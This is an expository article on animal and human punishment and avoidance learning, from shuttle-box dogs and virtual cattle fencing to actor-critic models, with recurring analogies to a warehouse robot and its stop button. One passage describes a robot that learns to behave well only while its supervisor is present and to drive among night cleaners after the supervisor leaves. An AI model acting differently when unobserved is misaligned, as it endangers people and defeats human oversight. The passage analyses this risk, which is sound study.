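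Players who had learned to avoid the dangerous planet used the shield more against the pirate ship than against the harmless one. The other 92 players showed no significant difference in shield use between the two ships, even though they could say which one attacked.

The 92 were probably paying attention. The researchers had already excluded 110 of their 245 recruits for failing attention checks, and the 92 clicked about as fast as the others. Scores on questionnaires about impulsiveness, anxiety and personality did not predict who would learn. Another possible explanation was the 1.5-second delay between a click and the arrival of a ship. A player who clicks quickly back and forth may well have clicked on the other planet in the meantime, and could easily blame the wrong one.

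### What telling people changed

Jean-Richard-dit-Bressel, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *A cognitive pathway to punishment insensitivity*, made the ship appear immediately, after 1.5 seconds or after 3 seconds. The delay did not significantly affect how well players avoided the dangerous planet. The chance of attracting a ship mattered much more. In a second experiment, players whose clicks attracted a ship 40 per cent of the time avoided the dangerous planet more than those whose clicks did so 20 or 10 per cent of the time.

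Players who were attacked more often also lost more points, so a third experiment kept the average loss the same. Some players had a 40 per cent chance of attracting a ship and lost 10 per cent of their points in each attack. Others had a 10 per cent chance and lost 40 per cent. Players learned to avoid the planet better when attacks were frequent and mild than when they were rare and severe.

In all three experiments, the players then received a message and diagram showing which planet had been attracting the pirates. They had to answer questions about this correctly before playing a final round. In *Causal inference and cognitive-behavioral integration deficits drive stable variation*, Zeng, Park and colleagues (2025) repeated the third experiment with 267 paid volunteers from 24 countries, aged 18 to 63, and found similar results throughout.

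| Experiment | Players | Avoided the planet from experience | Avoided it only after the message | Largely carried on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jean-Richard-dit-Bressel and colleagues, delay varied | 167 | 34 (20%) | 92 (55%) | 41 (25%) |
| Same paper, chance of a ship varied | 143 | 37 (26%) | 60 (42%) | 46 (32%) |
| Same paper, average cost held equal | 94 | 33 (35%) | 39 (41%) | 22 (23%) |
| Zeng and colleagues, average cost held equal | 267 | 70 (26%) | 126 (47%) | 71 (27%) |

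Across the four experiments, about a quarter of the players worked out the rule themselves, and nearly half followed it once they were told. This second group, the largest, had lacked only information. They already disliked the attacks and wanted points, and after the message they avoided the dangerous planet about as well as the players who had worked out the rule themselves.

Zeng and colleagues call the remaining quarter "compulsive", though only as a description of their behaviour. On average, these players changed their beliefs less after the message, and many who did change their beliefs went on clicking. After each round, the researchers asked players how they had divided their clicks and how they should have. The persistent players described their clicking accurately and thought it was a good strategy, so habit does not seem to be why they kept clicking.

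The persistent players may sometimes have been right to keep clicking on the dangerous planet. In the standard game, a click there wins 50 points on average and brings a one-in-five chance of losing a fifth of the player's total, which is an average loss of 4 per cent. A player with 5,000 points can therefore expect to lose 200. But a player with fewer than about 1,250 points can expect to lose less than 50, so it is still worth clicking on both planets. Overall, though, the persistent players won fewer points than everyone else after the message.

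Players were more likely to persist in this way if attacks had been rare. Jean-Richard-dit-Bressel and colleagues suggest that rare punishment leaves people with mistaken beliefs that are hard to correct with later information. Someone who has clicked on a planet dozens of times and rarely been attacked as a result has some reason for doubt when told that it is dangerous.

Zeng and colleagues invited their players back after six months, and 128 played again, with the planets and ships reassigned at random. Most fell into the same group as before, though the earlier result only moderately predicted the later one. Many players who had needed the message before needed it again. It had told them which planet was dangerous but had not made them better at working this out for themselves.

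### Punishment under one cue and not another

In the planets game, the warning comes after the act. The amber lamp instead comes on before the robot enters the corridor and marks the times when entering will lead to a stop. Psychologists call this arrangement discriminated punishment. When an act is punished only in the presence of a certain stimulus, animals usually suppress it mainly when that stimulus is present. Solomon's example is housebreaking a dog. The owner punishes the dog for urinating indoors but not outdoors, and the dog learns to wait until it is outside.

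Animals can time this restraint precisely. In one of Azrin's experiments with pigeons, the first peck after a fixed interval brought a shock. According to Church, the birds almost stopped pecking near the time the shock was due, so they received few shocks.

Suppression sometimes spreads beyond these limits. Church cites experiments in which punishing a response under one stimulus also reduced it under others, and one in which the response became more frequent under a safe stimulus. *Delay of punishment highlights differential vulnerability to developing addiction-like behavior*, by Solinas, Lardeux and colleagues (2024), gives a recent example of suppression that spread. About once a week, 48 rats had a session, marked by a flashing light, in which a press for sugar also brought a shock. The half that tolerated the least shock also pressed less in the next ordinary session, which had no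 light or shocks, but the more tolerant half did not. The less tolerant rats did not react more strongly to a hot plate, so they were probably not more sensitive to pain in general, but they behaved more anxiously in an open space.

Which stimulus marks the punished times matters to someone who stops machines. If the supervisor presses the button only when people are in the corridor, a robot that holds back only at those times has learned what the designer wanted. But if the supervisor leaves at six, the supervisor's presence predicts equally well when entering the corridor will lead to a stop. A robot that responds to that cue will behave well during the day but drive among the cleaners at night. Researchers have also studied this possibility in a gridworld with an absent supervisor.

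### What helps a learner connect act and consequence

Frequent punishment has the clearest benefit for learning. Church reports that shocks which suppress pecking when they follow most pecks may do nothing when they follow only a few. In the planets experiments, making punishment more severe did not make up for making it rarer, at least over a few minutes of play. Suppose a designer can deduct 5 points from the robot on 40 per cent of its trips into the corridor, or 20 points on 10 per cent. Either way, the robot loses an average of 2 points a trip. A Q-learning robot with a low learning rate would eventually value the corridor about equally in both cases, because it averages over what happens. People in a comparable situation learned much better when the punishments were frequent and mild than when they were rare and severe.

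The robot has another advantage over the players when the penalty is immediate. The Q-learning formula applies each deduction to the action the robot has just taken, so the robot does not have to work out which action was responsible. If the penalty comes several actions later, its problem is more like that of the players who blamed the wrong planet.

Punishment also deters more when it follows the act after only a short delay. In the experiment by Solinas and colleagues, rats received a sugar pellet for each press and then a shock, which became longer as they continued. They pressed about 22 times in a session when the shock was immediate, about 48 times when it was delayed by 6 seconds, and about 51 times when it was delayed by 12. A delay of 3 seconds made no significant difference on average. The planets game seems to suggest that delay doesn't matter, but the longest delay tested on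 people was 3 seconds, so their results are consistent with those of the rats. Individual rats differed here too. The more tolerant half already accepted more shock at a delay of 3 seconds, while the sensitive half did so only at 12.

The timing of a shock relative to an act can matter even when the difference is very small. Church describes an experiment by Lichtenstein, who shocked ten dogs when they began to eat. They stopped eating after an average of 1.7 shocks and ate nothing in the apparatus during 60 further trials over three days. Three other dogs were shocked when the food appeared, just before they could start eating, and they went on eating. Church writes that an animal shocked this way may be afraid of the food without being afraid to eat it.

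It also helps if the learner can get the same reward in another way. In an experiment by Whiting and Mowrer that Solomon describes, rats learned one route to food and then received shocks on it. Once they had stopped using it, the experimenters opened a new route to the food, and the rats never took the old one again. Solomon argued that punishment had seemed to work only temporarily in many earlier experiments because the animals had no alternative and had to "take a chance or go hungry".

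An alternative may make an act easier to give up without making it any clearer that the act causes the punishment. Two-thirds of the rats with two levers still pressed the dangerous one, although the safe one earned food at the same rate. But the safe lever could not replace the food lost by giving up the dangerous one, whereas the new route in Whiting and Mowrer's experiment led to the same food. The long way round the warehouse is like that new route, as long as the robot earns its 10 points either way and the extra distance is not too much of a disadvantage.

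A safe alternative can also have drawbacks. Solomon mentions preliminary observations of puppies that were swatted with a newspaper for eating horsemeat and rewarded for eating pellets. They ate the pellets eagerly, but when given only horsemeat, they starved rather than touch it. A robot trained this way might stay out of the corridor even if the long way round were blocked and the corridor had become safe.

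### Cattle behind a fence they cannot see

Farmers have begun to use a warning cue followed by a shock in virtual fencing. Each animal wears a collar that tracks its position by satellite. When the animal approaches a boundary set by the farmer, the collar sounds a tone, then delivers an electric pulse if the animal walks on. *Developing an Ethically Acceptable Virtual Fencing System for Sheep* (2018) reports a training trial with 30 ewes in which people operated the collars by hand. When a ewe came within three metres of a feed trough, her collar sounded a tone for one second. If she stopped or turned, the tone ended immediately and no pulse followed.

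This arrangement meets most of the conditions for learning about the act. The consequence is reliable, it comes soon after the warning, and a grazing animal can usually find grass elsewhere. The tone also comes early enough for the animal to avoid the pulse. A cow doesn't need to know where the boundary is, or which of its movements set off the tone, as long as it knows that walking on after the tone brings a pulse. Similarly, many players of the planets game recognised the pirate ship without knowing which planet had attracted it. But they could use a shield only half the time, whereas a cow can turn back after every tone.

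In *Tech-Savvy Beef Cattle* (2017), Angus heifers learned within about 48 hours to respond to the tone alone and so avoid most of the pulses. The fence had few effects on how much they stood, lay down or moved about. *Behavioral Adaptations of Nursing Brangus Cows to Virtual Fencing* (2023) reports that groups of cows with calves also learned quickly. They spent less time in the forbidden part of their enclosure and set off fewer warnings.

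*Pre-Exposure to an Electrical Stimulus Primes Associative Pairing* (2020) reports a trial in which some dairy heifers connected the tone with the pulse sooner than others. Earlier experience with an ordinary electric fence made learning faster. The individual differences may have come from how noticeable the tone was to each animal, how unpleasant it found the pulse or how much it wanted the food. The two-lever experiments suggest that differences in detecting the connection could also have contributed.

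Moving the fence in the Angus trial tested whether the heifers had learned about the tone or about a place. Heifers that had learned to fear a strip of pasture would have stayed away from it after the boundary shifted, but these entered the newly opened areas within about four hours. Crossing the old line now produced neither tone nor pulse. The heifers evidently relied on the tone and did not treat the place as dangerous for long. The Brangus cows also adjusted readily to changes in their boundaries.

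The same Angus heifers had behaved very differently in an earlier trial, when the experimenters tested them one at a time with feed beyond the virtual fence. Over eight tests, the heifers stopped approaching the feed altogether. *Tech-Savvy Beef Cattle* suggests that they may have learned where the fence was. Or the feed itself may have become a warning, as the levers do in Solomon's account of punishment.

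The same cattle learned a flexible rule in the paddock and something close to giving up in the feeding test. In the paddock, they could graze freely until a tone sounded, and their daily routine kept bringing them near the boundary. In the feeding test, there was only one attractive thing to approach, and they were punished for approaching it. The warehouse robot might learn to drive up to the corridor and check the lamp if it regularly passes the entrance on other jobs. If it is stopped every time it goes there, it may learn to stay in the loading bay.

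Moving the fence removes both the tone and the pulse, so the animals can discover the change by wandering. If a farmer disconnected the pulse but left the tone on, a cow that always turned back would not discover that the pulse was gone. Turning back also silences the tone, which may itself be rewarding.

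## Dogs that kept avoiding after the shocks stopped

In the early 1950s, a group of American psychologists trained dogs to jump away from an electric shock, then disconnected the shock and waited to see how long the dogs would keep jumping.

### The shuttle box

In 1953 Solomon and Wynne trained dogs in a shuttle box, which has two compartments separated by a barrier that a dog can jump. Each trial began with a signal, a change in the lighting. Ten seconds later, the floor on the dog's side delivered a strong shock, which lasted until the dog jumped to the other side. If the dog jumped within the ten seconds, no shock came.

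At first the dogs were slow to cross the barrier, even while the floor was shocking them. But Solomon reports that many needed only 5 to 15 trials before they began the unbroken run of successes that counted as mastery.

Other responses were much harder to teach. When Brogden trained 30 dogs to avoid a shock by lifting a forepaw, they needed roughly 200 to 600 trials. Solomon thought this was because a shock makes a dog lift its paw by reflex, within about a third of a second, and reflexes make poor avoidance responses. Similarly, people soon learned to prevent a shock by moving a knob along a slot, but many failed to learn to do it by twitching a toe. The responses that animals learned quickly also tended to last after the shocks stopped.

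*The Effects of Early Experience on the Emotional Responses to Pain* (Melzack, 1954) describes how Solomon, Kamin and Wynne kept presenting the signal without any shock. The dogs went on jumping over the barrier for all 200 test trials, with no change in the response.

The experimenters also tried more forceful ways to stop the jumping. On some trials they put a glass barrier between the compartments, so the dog had to stay through the signal and could learn that no shock followed. With other dogs they left the way open but electrified the far side, so the dog got a shock if it jumped. Either method alone stopped the jumping in only a minority of dogs. Many of the punished dogs jumped faster than before, and some yelped before they landed. Combining the two methods worked for most dogs.

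According to Solomon, shocking a dog for jumping usually makes it jump more readily. Punishing an avoidance response with the same unpleasant event that established it generally strengthens the response at first, though it may weaken later. Carlsmith trained some rats to run from a shock and others to run from a loud horn, then punished the running. The rats gave up sooner when the punishment differed from the event they had learned to avoid. A shock on the far side of the box may have been a sign to the dogs that shocks were still occurring, so they responded as they had learned to, by jumping.

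A supervisor could make the same mistake with a robot that has learned to dodge a stop, by stopping it again each time it dodges. A Q-learning robot should respond more sensibly than the dogs did, because it lowers the value it assigns to the action that led to the punishment.

### How can the absence of a shock strengthen a response?

A reward strengthens the behaviour that came before it. But when a dog jumps in time to avoid a shock, nothing happens, just as nothing happens after most other things it does, so it is unclear what strengthens the jumping. Lloyd and Dayan (2016), in *Safety out of control*, call this perhaps the "most venerable puzzle" in the study of how animals learn from unpleasant events.

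Early researchers tried to explain avoidance without a reward. The Russian physiologist Bekhterev had trained dogs to lift a leg at a signal that came before a shock, and he regarded the movement as a reflex like the salivating of Pavlov's dogs. Krypotos and colleagues point out two difficulties with this view. Dogs could usually make the movement voluntarily, and it cancelled the shock, whereas Pavlov's dogs got their food whether they salivated or not. The obvious alternative was that the absence of the shock rewarded the dog. Behaviourists, who then dominated psychology, objected that something that didn't happen cannot cause anything.

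Mowrer's two-factor theory, published in 1947, holds that relief from fear, rather than the absence of a shock, reinforces avoidance. In the first stage, the dog learns to fear the signal because shocks follow it. In the second, the dog jumps, gets away from the signal and feels less afraid, and this relief strengthens the jump. On this account the dog jumps to escape the signal, and preventing the shock is a by-product. Miller proposed instead that a rapid drop in pain strengthens the response. Melzack objected that people born unable to feel pain have no pain to reduce, yet learn to avoid injury almost as well as everybody else.

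Two-factor theory has its own difficulty explaining the 200 trials. Whenever a dog jumps in time, it gets the signal without the shock, which is how psychologists extinguish fear. As the fear fades, jumping brings less relief to strengthen the response, so the dog should become slower and eventually stop. If the shock is still connected, the dog then gets shocked again and the cycle starts over. Rats did behave like this in an experiment by Schlosberg that Solomon describes, in which they had to flex a paw to avoid shocks. Their successes weakened the response, a few more shocks revived it, and they never avoided more than 30 per cent of the shocks. The dogs in the shuttle box did not go through this cycle.

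### Avoidance without visible fear

Solomon, Kamin and Wynne compared the timing of the dogs' jumps with that of their bodily reactions to the signal. According to Melzack, about ten trials after training the dogs were already jumping before the reaction began. The end of fear could not have strengthened these jumps, because the fear had not yet started. Most of the dogs also kept jumping long after the bodily signs of fear had disappeared. In other experiments, animals still learned to avoid after researchers used surgery or drugs to block the nerves that carry these bodily signals to the brain.

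Defenders of the theory replied that they had never meant bodily reactions. Oxford University Press' *Chapter 10 Summary*, from a textbook on learning, gives the modern version, that fear is best understood as a central state or an expectancy. This is reasonable, since a person can expect something dreadful without a racing heart. But it makes the theory harder to test, because researchers can no longer measure an animal's body to show that it is unafraid.

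In 1954, Solomon and Wynne defended two-factor theory by pointing to the speed of the jumps. They suggested that a dog that jumps within a second or two leaves before the signal has had time to frighten it, so the fear is never aroused and never extinguishes. By their account, if something delays the dog, the fear comes back and the next jump brings relief again. Krypotos and colleagues report that fear returned when dogs could not make their avoidance response, even after the fear had seemed extinguished.

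Kamin, Brimer and Black tested the role of fear in another way in 1963. They trained rats in a shuttle box until each had avoided the shock 1, 3, 9 or 27 times in a row. They turned on the warning signal while the same rats were pressing a lever for food, and measured how much the pressing slowed. The rats with 27 successes slowed less than the rats with 9. More practice had made them better at avoiding and less afraid of the signal, although some fear remained.

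In an ordinary shuttle box, a jump both ends the signal and prevents the shock. An earlier experiment by Kamin separated these effects. Some rats' responses only ended the signal, and others' only prevented the shock. Both groups learned to some extent, but neither learned as well as rats whose responses did both. The second group should have learned nothing if relief from the signal were all that mattered. Krypotos and colleagues cite later experiments in which animals readily learned avoidance even though the signal stayed on after the response. A safety signal may explain this, if some other change after the response, such as a new location, had become one.

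Sidman removed the signal altogether in 1953. A rat receives brief shocks at regular intervals, and each press of a lever postpones the next one. If shocks come every 5 seconds and a press delays the next shock for 20 seconds, a rat that never presses gets 12 shocks a minute, and one that presses every 15 seconds gets none. Rats learn to press even though no light or tone tells them when. Two-factor theorists answered that the passage of time can act as a signal, because twenty seconds after a press feels different from two seconds after it, and only the longer wait ends in shock. This explanation is plausible for regular shocks, but it would not work if shocks came at random.

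### Fewer shocks, better expectations or natural defences

In 1966, Herrnstein and Hineline gave rats shocks at random times. Pressing a lever switched the rat for a while to a schedule with less frequent shocks. A shock could still come immediately after a press, so no interval was safe, but the rats learned to press anyway. Herrnstein and Hineline concluded that pressing was reinforced because it reduced the shock rate, and that the explanation did not need fear. A lower shock rate cannot be the only reinforcer, because Hineline later found that rats would also press merely to delay a shock, even when they received just as many. Similarly, pigeons will put off a timeout that they cannot cancel.

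A lower rate of shock explains why rats start pressing a lever, but it explains less well why they continue for so long after the shocks have ended, when pressing no longer reduces anything. The animal might persist because its experience after each response is the same as before, but this explanation requires it to somehow compare that experience with what would have happened if it had not responded.

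Seligman and Johnston built their cognitive theory around this comparison. They proposed that the dog expects a shock if it stays and no shock if it jumps, and that it prefers no shock. Each jump confirms what the dog expects from jumping but doesn't test what it expects from staying, so the expectation of shock can survive for 200 trials or more, however calm the dog has become. Seligman and Johnston kept a separate role for fear but said little about how fear and expectation affect each other. Lovibond later extended the theory by treating fear as a result of expectation. This explains why fear returns when the experimenter blocks the jump, since a dog that cannot jump should expect the shock again.

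De Houwer and colleagues compared the avoidance response to a switch that turns off the meaning of a danger signal. They gave volunteers two signals that led to shock and, for each signal, a different key that cancelled the shock. In a later phase, pressing one of the keys by itself also brought a shock. The volunteers still expected fewer shocks when they could use that key during its danger signal, much as the dogs kept jumping after jumping was punished.

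Some responses are much easier to learn than others, which expectation does not explain. Bolles argued that animals in the wild seldom have time to learn avoidance by trial and error, because the first mistake may be fatal. A frightened animal therefore falls back on natural defences such as fleeing, freezing or fighting. Bolles called these species-specific defence reactions, and thought that an animal only needs to learn what is dangerous to produce them. Rats learn to run to avoid a shock much faster than they learn to move their tails. They also take much longer to learn to avoid it by rearing on a running wheel than by running on the same wheel. Bolles thought they learn to rear only after shocks have punished their natural defences. Like running in rats, leaping out of a compartment is close to what a frightened dog would do anyway.

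Krypotos and colleagues found a hint of this in people. Volunteers saw one shape that always came before a shock and another that never did. The experimenters then removed the electrodes and had the volunteers approach or avoid the shapes on a screen. They were quicker to avoid the shape that had come before shocks, although they could no longer be shocked and had never gained anything by avoiding it. However, Bolles's theory does not easily explain why rats learn to press a bar faster when pressing lets them reach a safe place than when it only cancels the shock.

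Krypotos and colleagues propose that natural defences start avoidance, and that the absence of the shock, relief from the signal and the appearance of safety signals can all help to maintain it by reinforcing it. They also suggest that long practice may turn avoidance into a habit, which is automatic and slower to extinguish.

### An actor and a critic

Reinforcement learning offers a way to treat a missing shock as a real event for the learner. In the method called actor-critic, the program has two parts. The critic learns the value of each state. The actor stores a preference for each action in each state. Both learn from the prediction error, the difference between what the critic predicted and what the agent then got:

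prediction error = reward + γ · value of the new state − value of the old state

A dog that expects a shock and lands on the safe side has done better than it predicted. This positive prediction error strengthens the preference for jumping, even though the dog received no reward. The idea is close to Mowrer's, with the critic's negative value in place of fear and the positive error in place of relief.

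*Absence of "Warm-Up" during Active Avoidance Learning in a Rat Model* (Myers, Smith and colleagues, 2014) uses a model of this kind for rats that press a lever to avoid shock. It sets the reward at −4 for a shock and −0.2 for a lever press, to reflect the effort. The table applies these two numbers to a simplified dog that can only jump or stay. Both learning rates in the table are 0.5, far higher than a realistic model would use, so that the changes show within a few trials. Each trial ends after one choice, so the value of what follows is zero.

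| Trial | What happens | Prediction error | Value of the signal | Preference for jumping | Preference for staying |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Stays, gets a shock | −4.0 | −2.0 | 0 | −2.0 |
| 2 | Stays, gets a shock | −2.0 | −3.0 | 0 | −3.0 |
| 3 | Jumps | +2.8 | −1.6 | 1.4 | −3.0 |
| 4 | Jumps | +1.4 | −0.9 | 2.1 | −3.0 |
| 5 | Jumps | +0.7 | −0.55 | 2.45 | −3.0 |
| 6, shock disconnected | Jumps | +0.35 | −0.38 | 2.63 | −3.0 |

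On the third trial, the critic predicts −3, but the effort of jumping counts as only −0.2, so the error is −0.2 − (−3), or +2.8. Half of this is added to the value of the signal and half to the preference for jumping. As the jumps continue, the signal loses most of its threat while the preference keeps growing, the combination that Kamin, Brimer and Black found in rats. The preference persists without continued relief because nothing lowers it when the prediction errors shrink towards zero.

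Disconnecting the shock on the sixth trial changes nothing the dog experiences, because it jumps as usual. After many more jumps, the value of the signal settles at −0.2 and the preference for jumping at 2.8. Myers and colleagues use a common rule in which the probability of an action is proportional to e raised to the power of its preference. Under this rule, the dog would stay put about once in 330 trials, and the real dogs' test lasted only 200.

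Even when the dog lapses, staying and getting no shock, its preferences change little. The critic had predicted only −0.2, so the error is +0.2, and the preference for staying rises from −3 to −2.9. The next few jumps then seem slightly worse than staying, and the preference for jumping falls to 2.7. The next lapse would come after about 270 trials. The habit wears off only because jumping carries a small penalty. Without that penalty, the value of the signal would settle at zero and a safe lapse would produce no error.

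If the same dog learned by Q-learning instead and kept a separate value of −3 for staying, a single safe stay would raise that value to −1.5, and after four safe stays, staying would look better than jumping. A Q-learning agent can therefore unlearn avoidance quickly once it stays and nothing bad happens, but it seldom stays, because an agent that takes whichever action looks best will keep jumping. Two robots that both avoid a corridor might need very different amounts of evidence before they went back in, depending on which algorithm had trained them.

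Wistar Kyoto rats, an inbred strain that researchers use to study vulnerability to anxiety, learn to avoid faster than ordinary laboratory rats and usually take longer to stop once the shocks have ended. Myers and colleagues reproduced the difference by changing three settings in their model: how often the simulated rat tried something new, how strongly it tended to repeat itself, and how fast its critic learned. When they varied the settings separately, the critic's learning rate had the main effect on extinction.

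### Avoidance that slowly wears off

A real trial lasts several seconds, and the animal can jump at any point. *Computation in Psychotherapy, or How Computational Psychiatry Can Aid Learning-Based Psychological Therapies* (Moutoussis, Shahar and colleagues, 2018) describes an earlier simulation by Moutoussis and others that divides the time after the signal into six states, with the shock in the sixth. The simulated animal can jump to safety from any of the first five states, for a small penalty. During the first trials it cannot jump, so the shock lowers the value of state 6, then of state 5, and eventually of state 1.

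The simulation follows an experiment in which rodents first received unavoidable shocks about ten seconds after a light came on. The experimenters then opened the way to the other side and switched off the shocks at the same time. Over the next 20 trials, the animals jumped sooner and sooner, although none of their jumps had ever prevented a shock. This is hard to explain if only the prevention of shocks can teach avoidance. It fits two-factor theory and the simulation, in which the animal gains by moving from a state with a negative value to a safe one.

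The simulated animal soon learned to jump from state 1. After that, it rarely reached states 2 to 6, and their values stayed negative because it had no new experience of them. Occasionally it waited until a later state, such as state 3, and jumped about four seconds into the trial. No shock followed, so the value of state 3 became slightly less negative and the animal waited there a little more often. It jumped later and later until it stopped jumping. The real rodents followed the same course. After 270 trials, they were staying on their original side past the time when the shock used to arrive.

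A calculation with probabilities shows why a successful response provides no evidence of safety. Suppose a dog gives a probability of 20 per cent to the idea that the shock is disconnected. It also believes that if the shock is connected, staying leads to a shock nine times out of ten. Moutoussis and colleagues give Bayes' rule for this case:

P(safe | no shock) = P(safe) ÷ [P(safe) + P(no shock | dangerous) × (1 − P(safe))]

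If the dog stays and is not shocked, the probability that the box is safe rises from 20 per cent to 0.2 ÷ (0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8), or 71 per cent. After a second stay without a shock, it is 96 per cent. But if the dog jumps, it expects no shock even if the box is dangerous, so P(no shock | dangerous) is 1 and the probability of safety stays at 20 per cent, even after 200 jumps.

Moutoussis and colleagues also conclude from the formula that avoidance can slow the loss of a mistaken belief in danger but cannot strengthen it. A successful avoidance response leaves the belief unchanged, and each lapse without harm weakens it. People with anxiety disorders often grow more anxious and avoid more over time, so some other process must also be involved.

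Moutoussis and colleagues hypothesize that some people treat a harmless outcome as a near miss. A gambler who needs a six and rolls a five may feel that a six is on its way. Similarly, an anxious person who visits a café unharmed may conclude that something terrible almost happened. The visit would then strengthen the fear instead of weakening it. The researchers propose experiments to test this.

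### Making the learner wait

Avoidance can hide the evidence that the shocks have stopped. In response prevention, the experimenter or therapist presents the warning cue and blocks the usual response, so that the learner finds out what happens without it. In Moutoussis and colleagues' simulation of this, the animal could not jump, so it had to pass through all six states and discovered that the sixth no longer brought a shock. Once the treatment had made the later states less threatening, the animal began to stay in them by choice and learned the rest from experience, so the treatment did not have to bring the values all the way back to zero.

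This may also help explain why the glass barrier failed with so many dogs. The experimenters blocked only some trials, and the dogs could jump on the others. If a dog did not yet find waiting acceptable after the blocked trials, it would go back to jumping at the first opportunity and learn nothing more.

Therapists use the same method with people. In England, exposure with response prevention is the first-line treatment for adults with obsessive-compulsive disorder. A patient who fears contamination might touch a door handle and then refrain from washing. Therapists had kept patients in the feared situation until their anxiety fell, because two-factor theory predicted that leaving early would reward escape. Krypotos and colleagues report that patients improved about equally whether they stopped while their fear was high or low. Learning that the feared harm did not follow may have helped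 patients more than becoming calm by the end.

A precaution can keep people from learning that a situation is safe. A person who fears having a panic attack on a plane may fly with a tranquilliser in a pocket and credit the pill for the calm journey. Lovibond and colleagues produced this effect in the laboratory in 2009. Volunteers learned that certain signals led to a shock, which they could prevent by pressing a button. One of these signals then appeared repeatedly without any shock, while only some of the volunteers could use the button. When the experimenters later removed the button and showed the signal again, the volunteers who had been able to use it still expected a shock and showed more bodily arousal. The others had mostly learned that the signal was now harmless. Lovibond and colleagues called this protection from extinction, because having the button available had protected the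 volunteers' belief in the danger from the evidence against it.

The volunteers with the button had seen as many signals pass without a shock as the others, so the number of uneventful trials is a poor measure of how much a learner knows about its safety. To learn that its stops have ended, the warehouse robot would likewise have to stay under the lit lamp a few times, either by accident or because someone blocked its retreat. But blocking the retreat is itself an interruption, and some algorithms learn nothing from actions that others force on them.

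People can sometimes get the evidence before they stop avoiding. Moutoussis and colleagues describe a patient who avoided cafés because she believed that everyone who went in was very well dressed and that she would be mocked. As part of her therapy, she stood out of sight near a café for an hour and noted what people were wearing. Most were dressed casually and came to no harm, and she said this gave her the courage to start going in. She could learn this way because she had an explicit belief about what would happen and could check it by watching others. A learner that stores only the values of its own past actions can't use what it sees in the same way.

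### When an extinguished response returns

Extinction does not usually erase what the animal learned first. One sign of this is spontaneous recovery, the return of an extinguished response after a rest. Kimmel, Kearns and Anderson, in *Extinction instead of incubation following classical aversive conditioning in dogs*, paired a tone with a strong shock once for each of two dogs. The tone then raised the dogs' blood pressure. This effect disappeared after several more tones without a shock, came back four days later, and disappeared again when the tone was repeated. The dogs could not control the tone or the shock, so they had no avoidance response that could keep them from learning that the shocks had stopped. An experiment with two animals can only illustrate how readily fear of even a strong shock can fade when the animal has to hear the whole signal.

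Avoidance responses can recover in the same way. *Spaced extinction reduces conditioned response recovery* (2018) reports an experiment with rats in a two-way avoidance task, the same kind of task as the dogs' shuttle box. The response recovered less when the extinction sessions were spread out over time. Running all the trials in one afternoon, as an engineer might do to get a robot to give up an outdated precaution, would therefore be the wrong schedule for an animal.

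Many animals also avoid less at the start of a session than they did at the end of the previous one, and then improve, a pattern called warm-up. It can appear after a break of only 30 minutes, which makes simple forgetting unlikely, and it occurs even after the shocks stop. In Myers and colleagues' model, other behaviour during the break interferes with the learned response. The model predicted that if the interval between sessions fell from 48 hours to 24, ordinary rats would still show warm-up but Wistar Kyoto rats, an anxious strain, would not. An experiment confirmed both predictions. Warm-up makes a rat more likely to skip the response and find that no shock follows, so Wistar Kyoto rats may take longer to discover that the shocks have ended partly because they start every session avoiding at full strength.

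A simple table of action values would not show spontaneous recovery, because each new experience overwrites the old number, and the number stays the same while the robot is switched off overnight. The table could show renewal, which depends on a change of place, if the robot's states include its location. "Lamp lit, main warehouse" and "lamp lit, test hall" would then have separate entries, so engineers could extinguish the robot's caution completely in the test hall and leave the entry for the main warehouse unchanged.

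## Rats that work for a signal of safety

The compartment a dog reaches by jumping in time may itself become a safety signal, which would help explain why the dog keeps jumping. Experimenters can create a clearer signal by playing a sound after each successful response.

A sound can signal safety only if the animal otherwise expects a shock. A rat learns nothing new from a tone that is never followed by a shock in a harmless room, but in a box where shocks are frequent, the same tone predicts a period without them. Psychologists call such a tone a conditioned inhibitor of fear, because it reduces the fear that the surroundings arouse.

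In the 1930s Konorski and Miller noticed that an animal's defensive reaction to the warning signal weakened when it made an avoidance response. Konorski later proposed that stimuli produced by the response come to inhibit fear, and that this rewards the response. In his theory the relief comes from the arrival of a safe cue rather than from getting away from the warning cue, as in two-factor theory.

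A safety signal could therefore reinforce the response that produced it, so that the animal responds more often. It could also suppress avoidance while it lasts, because the animal is less afraid.

### A lever that makes a sound

Fernando, Urcelay and colleagues (2014) looked for both effects in *Safety signals as instrumental reinforcers during free-operant avoidance*. "Free-operant" means that the animal can respond at any time. The rats had no warning signal. If a rat went 15 seconds without pressing a lever, it received five brief shocks, 10 seconds apart, and then the 15-second countdown restarted. Pressing the lever during the countdown or the shocks started five safe seconds, during which a tone played for half the rats and white noise for the others. Presses during the sound had no effect, and the countdown restarted when the sound ended.

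After about a month of training, seven rats could choose between two levers. Both prevented shocks equally well, but only one made the sound. After three sessions the experimenters moved the sound to the other lever, and after three more they moved it back. The rats pressed more on whichever lever made the sound, although the difference was not significant in the middle phase alone. If the sound had simply made the rats more active, they would have pressed both levers more.

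The rats also preferred the sound lever in an hour-long session without shocks. Their average score, measured as the square root of presses per minute, was 1.2 on that lever and 0.6 on the other.

### Telling reinforcement from inhibition

Fernando and colleagues then gave the same rats a single lever and left out the sound in some sessions. In those sessions, a press still gave the rat five seconds of safety, but without the sound. They counted presses that prevented or ended shocks separately from presses during the safe period, when pressing had no effect. Removing the sound should reduce the effective presses if the sound reinforced pressing, and increase the ineffective ones if it suppressed pressing while it played.

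They repeated the test with longer shock-free periods before the shocks began. The sound itself always lasted five seconds.

| Average shock-free period | Useful presses with the sound | Effect of removing the sound on useful presses | Effect on presses during the safe seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 seconds | Most frequent | Fewer | More |
| 57 seconds | Less frequent | Fewer | No reliable change |
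| 117 seconds | Least frequent | Fewer | More |

The sound had both effects, which a simple count of all presses could have hidden. Rats pressed less when the shock-free periods were longer, probably because fewer shocks made the box less frightening. Longer periods did not significantly change how much the sound added to useful pressing, although Fernando and colleagues had thought that a sound introducing a longer safe period might be a better reward and so lead to more pressing.

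The researchers had not expected the gap in the last column. After seeing the results, they proposed that the sound has more fear to inhibit when the periods are short and signals more safety when they are long. At 57 seconds, neither effect may have been strong enough.

The useless presses also have an explanation that does not involve fear. Pressing never had any effect during the sound, so the rats may have learned to wait until it ended. Without the sound, they could no longer tell when pressing would not work.

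### Pressing out of habit

A rat that likes the sound might press the lever in order to hear it, or the sound might only strengthen a habit of pressing. To find out which, Fernando and colleagues made the sound more valuable to some rats by playing it while they were on morphine. Other rats received the morphine and the sound in separate sessions, as a comparison. Neither group had a lever during these sessions.

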